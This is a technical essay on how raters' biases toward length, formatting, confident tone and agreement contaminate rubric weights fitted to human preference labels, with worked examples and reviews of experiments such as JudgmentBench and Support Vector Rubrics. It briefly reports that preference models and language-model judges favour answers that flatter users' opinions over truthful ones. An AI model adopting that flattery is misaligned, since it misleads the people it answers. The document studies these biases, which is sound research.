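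Comparing the fitted weights with equal weights and with the true ones shows how well they perform as a whole. The variance of quality is 0.6² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.558, so its standard deviation is 0.747. The label adds 0.5² = 0.25 for length and 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the correlation between length and thoroughness, giving it a variance of 0.988 and a standard deviation of 0.994. Accuracy has a covariance of 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.69 with both quality and the label. Thoroughness has a covariance of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.48 with quality and 0.48 + 0.3 = 0.78 with the label. For each set of weights, the rubric total's covariance with quality or the label is the weighted sum of the corresponding covariances for accuracy and thoroughness. Dividing that sum by the standard deviations of the two variables being compared gives their correlation.

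| Weights (accuracy, thoroughness) | Standard deviation of total | Covariance with label | Correlation with label | Covariance with quality | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted (0.501, 0.630) | 0.915 | 0.837 | 0.920 | 0.648 | 0.948 |
| Equal (1, 1) | 1.612 | 1.470 | 0.917 | 1.170 | 0.971 |
| True (0.6, 0.3) | 0.747 | 0.648 | 0.873 | 0.558 | 1.000 |

The ranking on the labels is the exact reverse of the ranking on quality. The fitted weights rank first on the labels and last on quality, and the true weights rank last on the labels.

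If the differences follow a normal distribution, a correlation of *r* means that two scores rank the same answer higher in a fraction ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π of pairs. The fitted weights then match 87.2% of the annotators' choices, equal weights 87.0% and the true weights 83.8%. The fitted weights rank the better answer higher in 89.7% of pairs, equal weights in 92.4% and the true weights in 100%. A developer who compared the three sets by held-out agreement would choose the fitted weights, which identify the better answer least often.

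The fitted score also correlates better with the labels when the bias distorts the weights than when it doesn't. If length were uncorrelated with both items, least squares would recover the true weights, but the resulting score would have a correlation of only 0.831 with the labels, since neither item could serve as a proxy for length. When thoroughness can serve as a proxy, the correlation rises to 0.920.

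*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) used logistic regression to predict people's choices between long answers from differences in the answers' rubric scores. Coherence and completeness had the largest weights, with completeness at 0.41, while factuality had only a moderate one. Annotators who preferred longer answers would produce this pattern, but conciseness also had a moderate positive weight, which counts against length preference as the whole explanation. The pattern would also arise if the annotators couldn't check the facts.

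### When raters miss factual errors

Missing errors is a case of criterion deficiency, and the same formula covers it. Suppose length has no influence, but annotators notice only some factual errors and so give accuracy 0.2 of credit per standard deviation instead of 0.6. The bias is then −0.4 × accuracy. Its covariance is −0.4 with accuracy and −0.4 × 0.3 = −0.12 with thoroughness, and the equations become

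*s*(acc) + 0.3 × *s*(thor) = −0.4

0.3 × *s*(acc) + *s*(thor) = −0.12

The solution is −0.4 for accuracy and 0 for thoroughness, so the fitted weights are 0.2 and 0.3. The bias lowers only the accuracy weight, whatever the correlation between the items, because accuracy alone predicts this bias perfectly. The rubric reproduces the labels without error, but its correlation with quality is only 0.927.

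Deficiency distorts a rubric when annotators under-react to some aspects of quality more than others, and factual errors are harder to spot than a missing topic. If annotators instead gave every difference in quality two-thirds of the credit it deserved, every weight would fall by a third and no ranking would change. Bound and colleagues found an error of this uniform type in reports of earnings, where people with high earnings tended to err downwards relative to those with low earnings. They estimated that it could make other variables' effects on earnings look 10% to 17% too small.

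Deficiency and contamination can occur together. If annotators weight accuracy at 0.2 and length at 0.5, the shifts add up and the fitted weights are 0.10 for accuracy and 0.63 for thoroughness. By the same arithmetic as before, the fitted weights match 83.2% of the annotators' choices and equal weights match 77.6%. But the fitted weights rank the better answer higher in only 76.8% of pairs, against 92.4% for equal weights. Fitting therefore raises agreement by 5.6 points, close to the 6.4 points that Liang and colleagues reported for retail writing. A gain of this size is compatible with a large loss of quality, though it is not evidence that their weights are wrong.

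Medical answers are a likely example of the combination. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the answers people preferred in clinical cases were systematically longer than the ones they rejected, and that preference was negatively associated with the safety-critical parts of a rubric. This association held for both short and long case descriptions. If annotators had overlooked safety and rewarded nothing related to it, there would have been no association. They must therefore have rewarded something negatively associated with safety, and length is one candidate.

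### Logistic fits and non-negative weights

Bradley–Terry fits use a logistic curve rather than a straight line. Erdogdu, Bayati and Dicker (2016), in *Scalable Approximations for Generalized Linear Problems*, prove that if the predictors are normally distributed, the weights from a logistic fit are a constant times the least-squares weights. Their proof assumes nothing about how the labels arose, so it also covers biased labels. *Estimation of the Directions for Unknown Parameters in Semiparametric Models* (2023) gives a related result for the wider family of elliptical distributions, some of which have heavier tails.

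In the example, if length and the items are jointly normal, thoroughness therefore outweighs accuracy in the same ratio as before, 0.63 to 0.50. Adding a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, would not restore the right order at any strength. The squared hinge loss that Liang and colleagues used is even closer to least squares, differing only in that it ignores pairs already past the target lead.

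What changes in a logistic fit is the overall size of the weights. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes the amount of randomness in people's choices, so when the real choices are more erratic, the fit can only account for this by making all the weights smaller. Influences that the rubric leaves out have the same effect, even if they are unrelated to every item. Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, gives an approximate shrinkage factor,

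√(3.29 / (3.29 + variance of the omitted influence))

where 3.29 is the variance of the logistic distribution. If the omitted influence is correlated with the items, only the part they can't predict counts here. In the example this part has a variance of 0.151, the factor is 0.978, and the weights shrink slightly to about 0.49 and 0.62.

The shrinkage can be much larger. Mood simulated an item with a true weight of 1 and left an unrelated factor out of the fitted model. The fitted weight averaged 0.84 when the omitted factor also had a weight of 1, and 0.61 when it had a weight of 2. Careless clicks can also bias the weights. Hausman reports simulations in which misclassifying as few as 2% of outcomes noticeably biased the coefficients, even in large samples.

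If all the weights shrink by the same factor, the same answer still wins. Cramer (2006) points out in *Robustness of Logit Analysis* that leaving out a factor unrelated to the others preserves the relative sizes of the coefficients and the ranking of cases. The scale of the weights matters when a developer reads the totals as probabilities, or compares raw weights between tasks whose annotators were not equally consistent.

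Shrinkage also makes a single raw weight hard to interpret. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) notes that when an omitted influence is positively correlated with a predictor, the predictor's coefficient can still be too low, because the shrinkage may outweigh the upward bias. A developer should therefore look at the ratios between weights.

Many rubric fits also forbid negative weights. This doesn't affect the example so far, since both fitted weights are positive. But suppose annotators give accuracy a weight of 0.2 and length 1.2. An unrestricted fit then gives accuracy −0.04 and thoroughness 1.09, so the rubric slightly penalises accuracy. If negative weights are forbidden, accuracy gets 0 and thoroughness 1.08. The restriction removes the penalty but leaves the inflated weight on thoroughness nearly unchanged. It also makes the problem harder to notice,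 because a negative weight on accuracy would alert most developers, whereas a zero could mean that accuracy matters little for the task.

### Why more labels do not help

As the number of labels grows, the fitted weights converge to *w*\* + Σ⁻¹ Cov(*x*, *b*), which differs from the true weights *w*\* unless the second term is zero. In the least-squares version of the length example, 100 pairs give a 95% interval for thoroughness of roughly 0.55 to 0.71, and 10,000 pairs narrow it to about 0.62 to 0.64. Both intervals exclude the true weight of 0.30, so a developer with the larger sample would be more confident in a wrong estimate.

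Recruiting more annotators has a similar effect. People differ in their taste for length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, participants who more often asked for shorter responses in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. If annotators get their pairs at random, a single set of weights for everyone depends on their average taste. If half of them gave length a weight of 1 and the other half ignored it, the fitted weights would be the same 0.50 and 0.63. Adding annotators makes the estimate of that average more precise but doesn't move the average towards zero.

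Comparing agreement on the fitting labels and held-out labels doesn't expose a shared rater bias either. Liang and colleagues' final weights agreed with 90.42% of the pairs used to fit them and 88.96% of held-out pairs. A gap like this mostly reflects noise specific to the fitting sample, whereas a bias present in both sets of labels raises both figures.

### What the example assumes

The calculation treats target quality as a weighted sum of the items, but a single error, such as a wrong drug dose, can ruin medical advice however thorough the rest is. In such cases the "true weights" are only the best linear approximation, and even a perfect criterion would yield a rubric that makes mistakes. The bias can be nonlinear, because the formula uses only its covariance with the items. For example, raters might prefer longer answers up to a point and shorter ones beyond it, and the weights would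 absorb whatever linear trend remained across the sampled pairs.

The example also holds only if the correlations stay the same across sets of answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially the same formula to measure how much a reward model relies on features such as length, and stresses that the result depends on the answers in the sample as well as on the reward model.

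The correlation between length and thoroughness could easily change. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that, among answers to the same question, length had a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 with the rubric score for each of six judge models, apparently because answers that covered more of the rubric's items were longer. The link disappeared across writers. For example, one model whose answers averaged 234 characters outscored another whose answers averaged 538.

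Suppose a developer fits the weights while length and thoroughness have a correlation of 0.6, then applies them to answers from new models for which the correlation is zero. The fitted weights' correlation with the labels drops from 0.920 to 0.788. Equal weights now reach 0.807 and the true weights 0.831, so the order of the three sets of weights by correlation with the labels reverses, even though the annotators' tastes haven't changed.

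Finally, the item scores in the example contain no error. If the judge model made random errors when scoring accuracy, least squares would pull accuracy's weight towards zero, which Hausman calls the "Iron Law of Econometrics". Thoroughness would gain some of the lost weight because it overlaps with accuracy. A surprisingly low weight on accuracy could therefore come from a poor judge model rather than from the people who supplied the labels.

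## Which biases human preference labels carry

How much raters' tastes distort a rubric's weights depends on what raters like. The features that researchers have studied most include length, formatting, a confident tone and agreement with the user. Evidence that people like one of these features is not enough to establish a bias, because headings can make advice easier to follow and a longer answer may contain more information. A preference for a feature is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds what the feature adds to target quality.

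### Length as a sign of quality

In many preference datasets, the longer answer wins more often than not. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. The figure for PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with 21 models about values and contested topics, is 57.7%, and choosing at random would match 50%. In other datasets, the difference in length is tiny. Oprea and Bâra (2026) report in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that in HH-RLHF, a set of about 169,000 comparisons released by Anthropic, the chosen responses average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words.

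Neither result is evidence of bias by itself, because length and quality often go together. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, longer answers to the same question scored higher, apparently because they covered more of the rubric, but a wordy style didn't raise scores. One model family's answers were about 2.3 times as long as the other's, yet the two families averaged 0.868 and 0.875 of full marks. The lowest- and highest-scoring of the six sets of answers, at 0.790 and 0.934, both came from the terse family. But the judges were language models working from a marking scheme, so the result doesn't show that human raters are equally indifferent to length.

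A raw correlation can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinicians gave failing marks for accuracy to 49.6% of the longer answers and 24.1% of the shorter ones. But the failure rate also rose from 23.7% on short case descriptions to 38.7% on long ones, so the longer answers may have failed more often because the cases were harder.

The clinicians also rated the two answers they were choosing between, so their ratings can be used to compare explanations for 5,168 of their choices. Differences in accuracy and harmlessness gave a pseudo-R-squared of 0.551, where 0 means that a model predicts no better than chance. Differences in length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588, and all the features together gave 0.731. *Preferred, Not Safer* concludes that "surface" features explain slightly more of the choices than safety does. The label "surface" is too strong,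 because a clinician who calls an answer incomplete may be pointing to a missing warning. The two groups of features also overlap a great deal, since otherwise the combined figure would be much higher.

The clinicians preferred the answer they rated as less accurate in only 2.1% of choices. In another 36.9%, they rated the two answers as equally accurate, so something other than accuracy must have decided their choice.

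*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of length bias for reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. A reward model doesn't have to be neutral about length, but extra words alone shouldn't lead it to prefer an incorrect answer. Applying the same standard to people requires an experiment that changes an answer's length.

### JudgmentBench

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, mainly to compare scoring legal work on a rubric with choosing between two answers. They took 30 tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief and revising an indemnification clause, from a private benchmark owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. Each task came with a rubric written by legal experts.

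Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 answers to each task at each of three levels, so that they would know in advance which answers ought to win. The prompt asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance.

The 51 lawyers had between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of 10. On one task, a lawyer used the rubric to score one answer from each level. On the next, the lawyer chose between the answers in each of the three possible pairs. In total, the lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 choices.

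Yang and colleagues then pooled the judgments on each task and checked whether they put the three levels in the intended order. The average rank correlation was 0.908 for choices and 0.150 for rubric scores. The gap was much smaller for individual judgments. A single choice favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time, and a comparison of two rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling the choices produced a nearly perfect ranking because they favoured the higher level modestly but consistently. Choices were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment against 4.7 for the rubric.

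This is a weaker reason than it seems to trust preference labels over rubrics, and so to fit rubric weights to them, because the instruction to write better answers also produced longer ones. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, and the higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs. A lawyer who always picked the longer answer would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly. The rubric scores tracked neither intended quality nor length very well.

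Yang and colleagues therefore reversed which answer was longer. They took pairs that lawyers had already judged, kept the excellent answer, and generated a new version of the intermediate one that was longer than the excellent answer by about as much as the original had been shorter. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the original intermediate answer had 500, the new one would have about 1,500. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 of these comparisons.

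| Comparison | Number | Excellent answer wins, original lengths | Excellent answer wins, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

To estimate how much of the original preference went with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Write *L* for this effect and *Q* for everything else that favours the excellent answer, both in percentage points:

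70.3 = 50 + *Q* + *L*

43.7 = 50 + *Q* − *L*

Subtracting the second equation from the first and halving the result gives an *L* of 13.3, which leaves 7.0 for *Q*. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. If both answers were the same length, the excellent one would win 57.0% of the time. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 43.5% to 94.2% for length's share.

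Yang and colleagues warn that this share may not all be bias. Good legal work often deals with edge cases and competing interpretations, so a longer answer may contain more useful analysis. Regenerating an answer to fit a word count may also change its quality in other ways. The concern is serious because the new intermediate answers were typically about three times as long as the originals, and some may have been better than the excellent answers they beat.

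The experiment shows that the lawyers' choices depended heavily on length or on something that came with it, but they didn't behave as if they simply wanted more words. In the original pairs, they chose the higher-level answer 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest (at most 337 words) and 65.7% of the time when it was largest (at least 962 words).

### Exaggerated features

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to keep the content of answers fixed while having a language model rewrite them to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. Because rewriting can change an answer in unintended ways, they had the model rewrite the exaggerated version without the feature, and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote counted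 as the human preference.

People mildly disliked the exaggerated features on average, with a mean correlation of −0.12 between a feature and the human choice. The mean correlation with a strong reward model's choice was +0.36. Across the reward models and language-model judges, the model's choice contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models contradicted the majority more than half the time.

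Biases in preference models are poor evidence about biases in people. A developer who fits rubric weights to a language model's choices instead of people's should expect a different kind of contamination, and probably more of it.

The reward models may have acquired some of their preferences from slight imbalances in their training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. The trained models' preference for jargon was much stronger.

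The human figure of −0.12 is an average over five features, so it is only indirect evidence about length. Still, it suggests that people may like longer answers mainly because they usually contain more substance, which could reconcile this experiment with the lawyers' choices. The verbose rewrites spread the same points over more words, whereas the longer answers the lawyers chose had room for more analysis.

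In some settings people prefer shorter answers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared Reddit users' preferences with GPT-5.1's on questions from a forum about academic life. The users generally preferred concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 preferred longer, more formal ones. On that forum and one for legal advice, the model and the users agreed on only about 30% of pairs.

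### Formatting

People and models both prefer formatted answers. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs, so people must also have chosen the list in most pairs. In the training data, when only one answer had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time.

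Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found a similar preference without deciding in advance what to look for. For each of seven preference datasets, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents each pair of answers by a few differences from a list of 32. A language model described each difference in words, and the team kept only the descriptions that held up on other pairs. They used logistic regression to estimate how each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

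In the Chatbot Arena data, Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points. Chatbot Arena's operators have been trying to separate the effect of style from that of substance since 2024. In Community Alignment, a dataset in which people chose between answers expressing different values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points.

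Because Movva and colleagues controlled for length, these effects are not just a preference for longer answers. But they are correlations, and on Chatbot Arena the models that use more formatting may also write better answers. This explanation is less plausible for Community Alignment, where a single model wrote all the answers to each prompt.

None of these results shows how much of the preference is excessive, because the averages combine cases where a list helps the reader with cases where it doesn't. A list of steps is easier to follow while cooking or fixing a bicycle, so a rater who chooses it may be recognising real quality. But a list can also break up an argument that depends on the connections between its points, and a rater who prefers it there is rewarding the format beyond its value.

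### Confident tone

In 2024, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found that an answer's assertiveness skewed how many factual errors annotators reported in it. If assertive answers seem more accurate than they are, annotators will give too little credit for accuracy and too much for confidence. Movva and colleagues have since found preferences both for and against a confident tone.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
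|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |

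The setting explains much of the variation. PRISM's designers encouraged people to discuss subjects like abortion and religion, where many wanted the model to engage without taking sides. On Reddit, people asking for advice often want a clear recommendation. The result for HH-RLHF is hard to interpret because the feature combines admitting uncertainty with avoiding the question, and an annotator could reject an evasive answer without preferring confident answers.

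Training may still not preserve this distinction. Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn from these labels to avoid expressing any uncertainty, and they cite earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence. A rubric item such as "admits what is uncertain" could similarly receive too little weight because the answers that satisfied it were often unhelpful for other reasons.

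Wedgwood and colleagues also found that people don't always prefer certainty. In a combined sample from Chatbot Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment, people tended to prefer answers that embraced flexibility or uncertainty over answers about concrete structures and measurable processes. All three language models they tested as judges tended to have the opposite preference.

Both teams removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results provide little evidence about the situation that worried Hosking and colleagues, where a confident answer is wrong and the annotator can't tell. That situation is common in medical and legal questions, and the 2024 finding remains more relevant to it than the newer correlations.

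### Agreement with the user

According to Lamparth and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that matching the user's beliefs was among the features that best predicted human preferences. They also found that a preference model favoured some answers that flattered the user's views over truthful ones.

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' later experiment, the prompts expressed opinions, for instance that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and one of the two answers agreed excessively with the opinion. People chose that answer about 50% of the time. Language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while the reward models were much closer to people.

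This is good evidence that people don't automatically reward flattery, but it may understate the problem in ordinary use. Bharadwaj and colleagues generated the opinions themselves, so the raters were reading answers that agreed with somebody else. People who find that annoying may still enjoy agreement with their own opinions. On sites like Chatbot Arena, people vote on answers to their own questions.

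The preference datasets also disagree about criticism. In Community Alignment, annotators disliked a critical stance, and answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism had a win rate 12 points higher. Reddit users preferred a critical stance, perhaps partly because they are often voting on advice to a stranger.

### When people's taste is the target

Whether a bias counts as contamination depends on what the criterion is meant to measure. If a company wants a chatbot whose answers people enjoy reading, then weights that reflect people's taste in layout are correct, and removing that taste from the labels would make the criterion deficient.

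The argument is strongest for formatting. Readers know best which layout they find pleasant, and they can judge it at a glance. Movva and colleagues treat the choice between lists and paragraphs as a legitimate matter of taste, and consider it safer to personalise than political views. In the Community Alignment dataset, this preference varied more between annotators than any other feature they examined. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. When they gave each annotator a personal weight for this one feature, based on up to 16 conversations, they predicted that person's other choices slightly better.

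A rubric with one set of weights imposes the majority's taste on the other 18%. If the raters are not the eventual users, even the majority's taste may be wrong for them. For example, Chatbot Arena users strongly prefer an informal tone, while PRISM participants strongly dislike it.

Some strong patterns in the labels reflect what was relevant to the question rather than the annotators' tastes. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A rubric fitted to these choices could give almost no weight to an item on environmental impact, even for questions where that impact matters.

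Confidence is a harder case for the argument than formatting, because people usually value it as a sign that an answer is correct. Someone who picks the more confident answer about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets wants to avoid a dangerous interaction and would reverse the choice on learning that the answer was wrong, whereas someone who likes bullet points would probably still like them after learning that they add no information. As a rough test of whether a preference belongs in the target, a developer can ask whether it would survive this kind of discovery. A preference for agreement would often fail too, and whether a preference for length passed would depend on what the extra words contained.

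Finally, a user's choice can affect other people. The strongest preference Movva and colleagues found among Chatbot Arena users was against refusals, which lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points. In the examples they read where this feature was strongest, the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and the winning answers often contained unsafe material. Few developers would accept this preference as part of the target, even if they accept users' taste for bullet points.

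## How the choice of items lets bias in or keeps it out

Fitting can put weight only on items in the rubric, so the choice of items determines which of the raters' tastes can affect the score.

Some rubrics need items that name a surface feature, such as "well formatted." EcomWriteBench has several, because an app can't display a badly formed recommendation. But if raters care about formatting more than they should, the fitted weight for this item will be too high.

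An item can also describe real quality and still correlate with a surface feature, as "thorough" does with length. Deleting the item is not a simple fix, because thoroughness matters.

Finally, a developer can have a language model compare chosen and rejected answers and write rubric items that explain the difference. If annotators chose answers because they had headings, the model may write an item such as "organises the answer under clear headings", which builds the bias into the rubric before the developer fits any weights.

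Suppose the developer in the earlier example adds length, a surface item, to accuracy and thoroughness. Least squares now recovers the exact weights behind the labels: 0.6 for accuracy, 0.3 for thoroughness and 0.5 for length. Both substantive weights are correct because thoroughness no longer stands in for length. But the total score is a worse measure of quality because it now contains all of the raters' bias. Its correlation with quality falls from 0.948 to 0.873, and it ranks the better answer higher in 83.8% of pairs instead of 89.7%, even though its agreement with the labels rises to 100%.

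### What non-negative weights block

Forbidding negative weights stops a rubric from using an item backwards, for example by rewarding padding through a negative weight on "avoids padding". But most surface bias can enter through positive weights. Raters favor answers that are "well formatted" or "thorough", so those items get positive weights anyway and the restriction never affects them. The restriction helps even less with items discovered from preference pairs, because developers ask the model what the chosen answer does better. Raters' preference for long answers then appears as a positive weight on "explores the topic in depth".

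### A rule for leaving items out

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, whose arrest simulation showed that an extra input can worsen predictions of behaviour, also proved when this must happen. Suppose a model predicts a biased label from some features. Adding another feature increases the model's mean squared error in predicting the true outcome if, given the existing features, the new feature's correlation with the true outcome is zero or has the opposite sign from its correlation with the label. The result assumes that the prediction is linear in the new feature, as a rubric total is.

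In the arrest example, the label is a future arrest and the true outcome is future behaviour. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably offended less, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future, yet more likely to be arrested. With the settings that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used and no effect of neighbourhood on behaviour, the neighbourhood's covariance, given past arrests, is +0.31 with later arrests and −0.06 with later behaviour. A model trained on arrests therefore adjusts its estimate of behaviour for neighbourhood in the wrong direction.

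In the linear case, the theorem reduces to a short expression. Write *c* for the weight that the fit gives the new feature, *t* for the weight it would get in a fit to the true outcome, and *v* for the feature's average variance once the other features are known. Adding the feature changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

*v* × *c* × (*c* − 2*t*)

A feature does harm if its true weight *t* is zero or has the opposite sign to its fitted weight *c*. It also does harm if the two weights have the same sign but the fitted weight is more than double the true one.

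In the worked example, length has a fitted weight of 0.5 but a true weight of 0, so the developer should drop it. Thoroughness is harder to decide, because its fitted weight is 0.63 and its true weight is 0.30. Including it raises the squared error slightly, from 0.082 to 0.099. But squared error also penalises totals for being on too large a scale, which doesn't affect which answer scores higher. The rubric ranks the better answer higher in 89.7% of pairs when it includes both accuracy and thoroughness, compared with 87.5% for accuracy alone, so a developer who cares about ranking should keep thoroughness despite its inflated weight.

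To test a rubric item such as "uses headings and lists", the developer would compare answers with the same scores on the other items. If people prefer the answers with more headings, but those answers are no better or slightly worse, the developer should drop the item. An item can even be associated with higher preference but lower quality. Suppose the judge model's thoroughness score depends partly on length, as an arrest record depends partly on policing. If two answers have the same thoroughness score, the longer one probably covers less than the shorter one, but raters may still prefer it. An item that rewarded length would then make the total score a worse measure of quality.

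Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also examined a healthcare case. Health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs, and often pick them with models that predict future medical costs. Costs are a biased label for need, because unequal access to care leads to higher spending on white patients than on equally sick Black patients. The study compared two models trained to predict costs. One used 150 predictors, covering demographics, current health and past spending, while the other used only the 128 predictors for current health. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it enrolled more Black patients.

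The data were a synthetic copy of the real records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also removed the 22 predictors all together, so the result supports leaving out inputs tied to the label's bias but doesn't test the sign rule on each one.

They could check the outcome because the data included later illnesses. A rubric developer can calculate an item's correlation with the labels, but the rule also requires its correlation with target quality, which can't be calculated from the labels alone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample or trying a range of plausible assumptions about it. They also prove that if the label differs from the truth only by noise unrelated to the features, extra features don't make the ideal prediction worse. A developer therefore needs a specific suspicion about what raters reward to justify leaving an item out.

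### Items discovered from preference pairs

Developers have good reason to look for items in preference pairs, since models that see only the prompt often write poor ones. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two people used a list of items to choose between answers to 100 prompts. Their choices matched the existing preference labels 92% of the time with human-written items, but only 61% of the time with items written by a Gemini model.

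In one case, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written items check whether the answer points out that the rate is missing. The model-written items check only the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes a 3% rate scores best. Reweighting the model-written items could not fix this, because none of them covers the missing rate.

Showing the model both answers helps it find what separates them, but it also makes the preference label the test of a good item. *OpenRubrics* (2025) generates items from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers and keeps only those consistent with the preference label. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, have a model collect evidence about each answer and write items from the differences. They discard the items if a judge using them picks the rejected answer. Lv, Zhou and colleagues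 (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, train a model to write items and weights together. Part of its reward is +1 if the weighted total favours the report that experts preferred and −1 if it doesn't.

Checking a list of rubric items against annotators' preferences can throw out the right items. Suppose an annotator compares two answers about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets and chooses the neat but uninformative one. A list dominated by "states the main risk" fails the check because it favours the other answer, while a list dominated by "is easy to scan" passes.

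In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) go further and have the model revise its items until they reproduce the label, with a limit of ten revisions. On HelpSteer3, an open dataset of human preferences, revision raised agreement with the labels from 86.1% to 95.8%. In some of the pairs that agreed only after revision, the original items may have been right and the label wrong.

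The check still seems to do more good than harm. Xie and colleagues compared it with revising the items without looking at the label. On RM-Bench, which partly tests resistance to wordiness, checked items reached 88.1% and unchecked ones 85.8%. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, the two were nearly equal.

### Support Vector Rubrics on RubricBench

*Support Vector Rubrics* provides the best evidence that discovered items can resist surface bias. For each of about 36,600 HelpSteer3 pairs, the language model GPT-OSS-120B proposed items that the preferred answer satisfied better than the rejected one. Merging and pruning left 1,024 items.

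For a new prompt, a small network selects six items without seeing the answers. A judge model compares the two answers on each item, and the system combines the results using non-negative weights. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty for selecting near-duplicate items, although the method's name alludes to support vector machines.

Between training rounds, the system looks for pairs it gets wrong or barely gets right. GPT-OSS-120B then writes hard negatives for them, which are answers that look plausible to a casual reader but are worse in substance. These are added to the training data as rejected answers and prompt the model to propose more items.

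RubricBench, the main test, has 1,147 pairs from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs likely to mislead a judge. A pair qualified if the rejected answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, better formatted or more confident in tone. Pairs with complex instructions or faulty reasoning also qualified, so not every pair tests surface bias. Annotators wrote the human items from the prompt alone, so the form of the answers could not influence them.

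| Part of RubricBench | Items the judge wrote | Support Vector Rubrics | Items people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 54.7% | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Instruction following | 69.4% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Science and maths | 64.4% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| Code | 59.0% | 83.4% | 86.4% |
| Safety | 48.8% | 83.8% | 92.5% |
| Overall | 59.0% | 82.8% | 83.1% |

All three columns use the same judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The overall gap between discovered and human-written items may be closer to 1 point than to 0.3 points, because the column for human-written items averages about 84.0% when weighted by the size of each part.

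The safety gap comes from only about 80 pairs, or roughly 67 correct answers against 74. But the system also did worse on the safety parts of RewardBench and RewardBench 2, where it scored 82.8% and 72.4%, while the same judge without any items scored 91.4% and 83.3%. Only 33 of the 1,024 items concern safety. *Support Vector Rubrics* attributes this to a shortage of HelpSteer3 pairs about refusals, and a model can't derive an item from a contrast that the labels rarely contain.

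RubricBench is a hard test for a rubric that has learned to reward length, because the longer answer is often the rejected one. A rubric that rewards brevity for its own sake would get many of the same pairs right. RM-Bench helps to separate these possibilities. Liu and colleagues describe its hardest tier as a direct measure of resistance to biases such as wordiness. *Support Vector Rubrics* reports scores of 96.2% on the easiest tier and 83.9% on the hardest with its rubric items, compared with 93.9% and 81.8% for the judge alone. The items raised both scores by about two points and left the gap between the tiers at about 12, so they seem to have made the judge better in general without making it much less sensitive to style.

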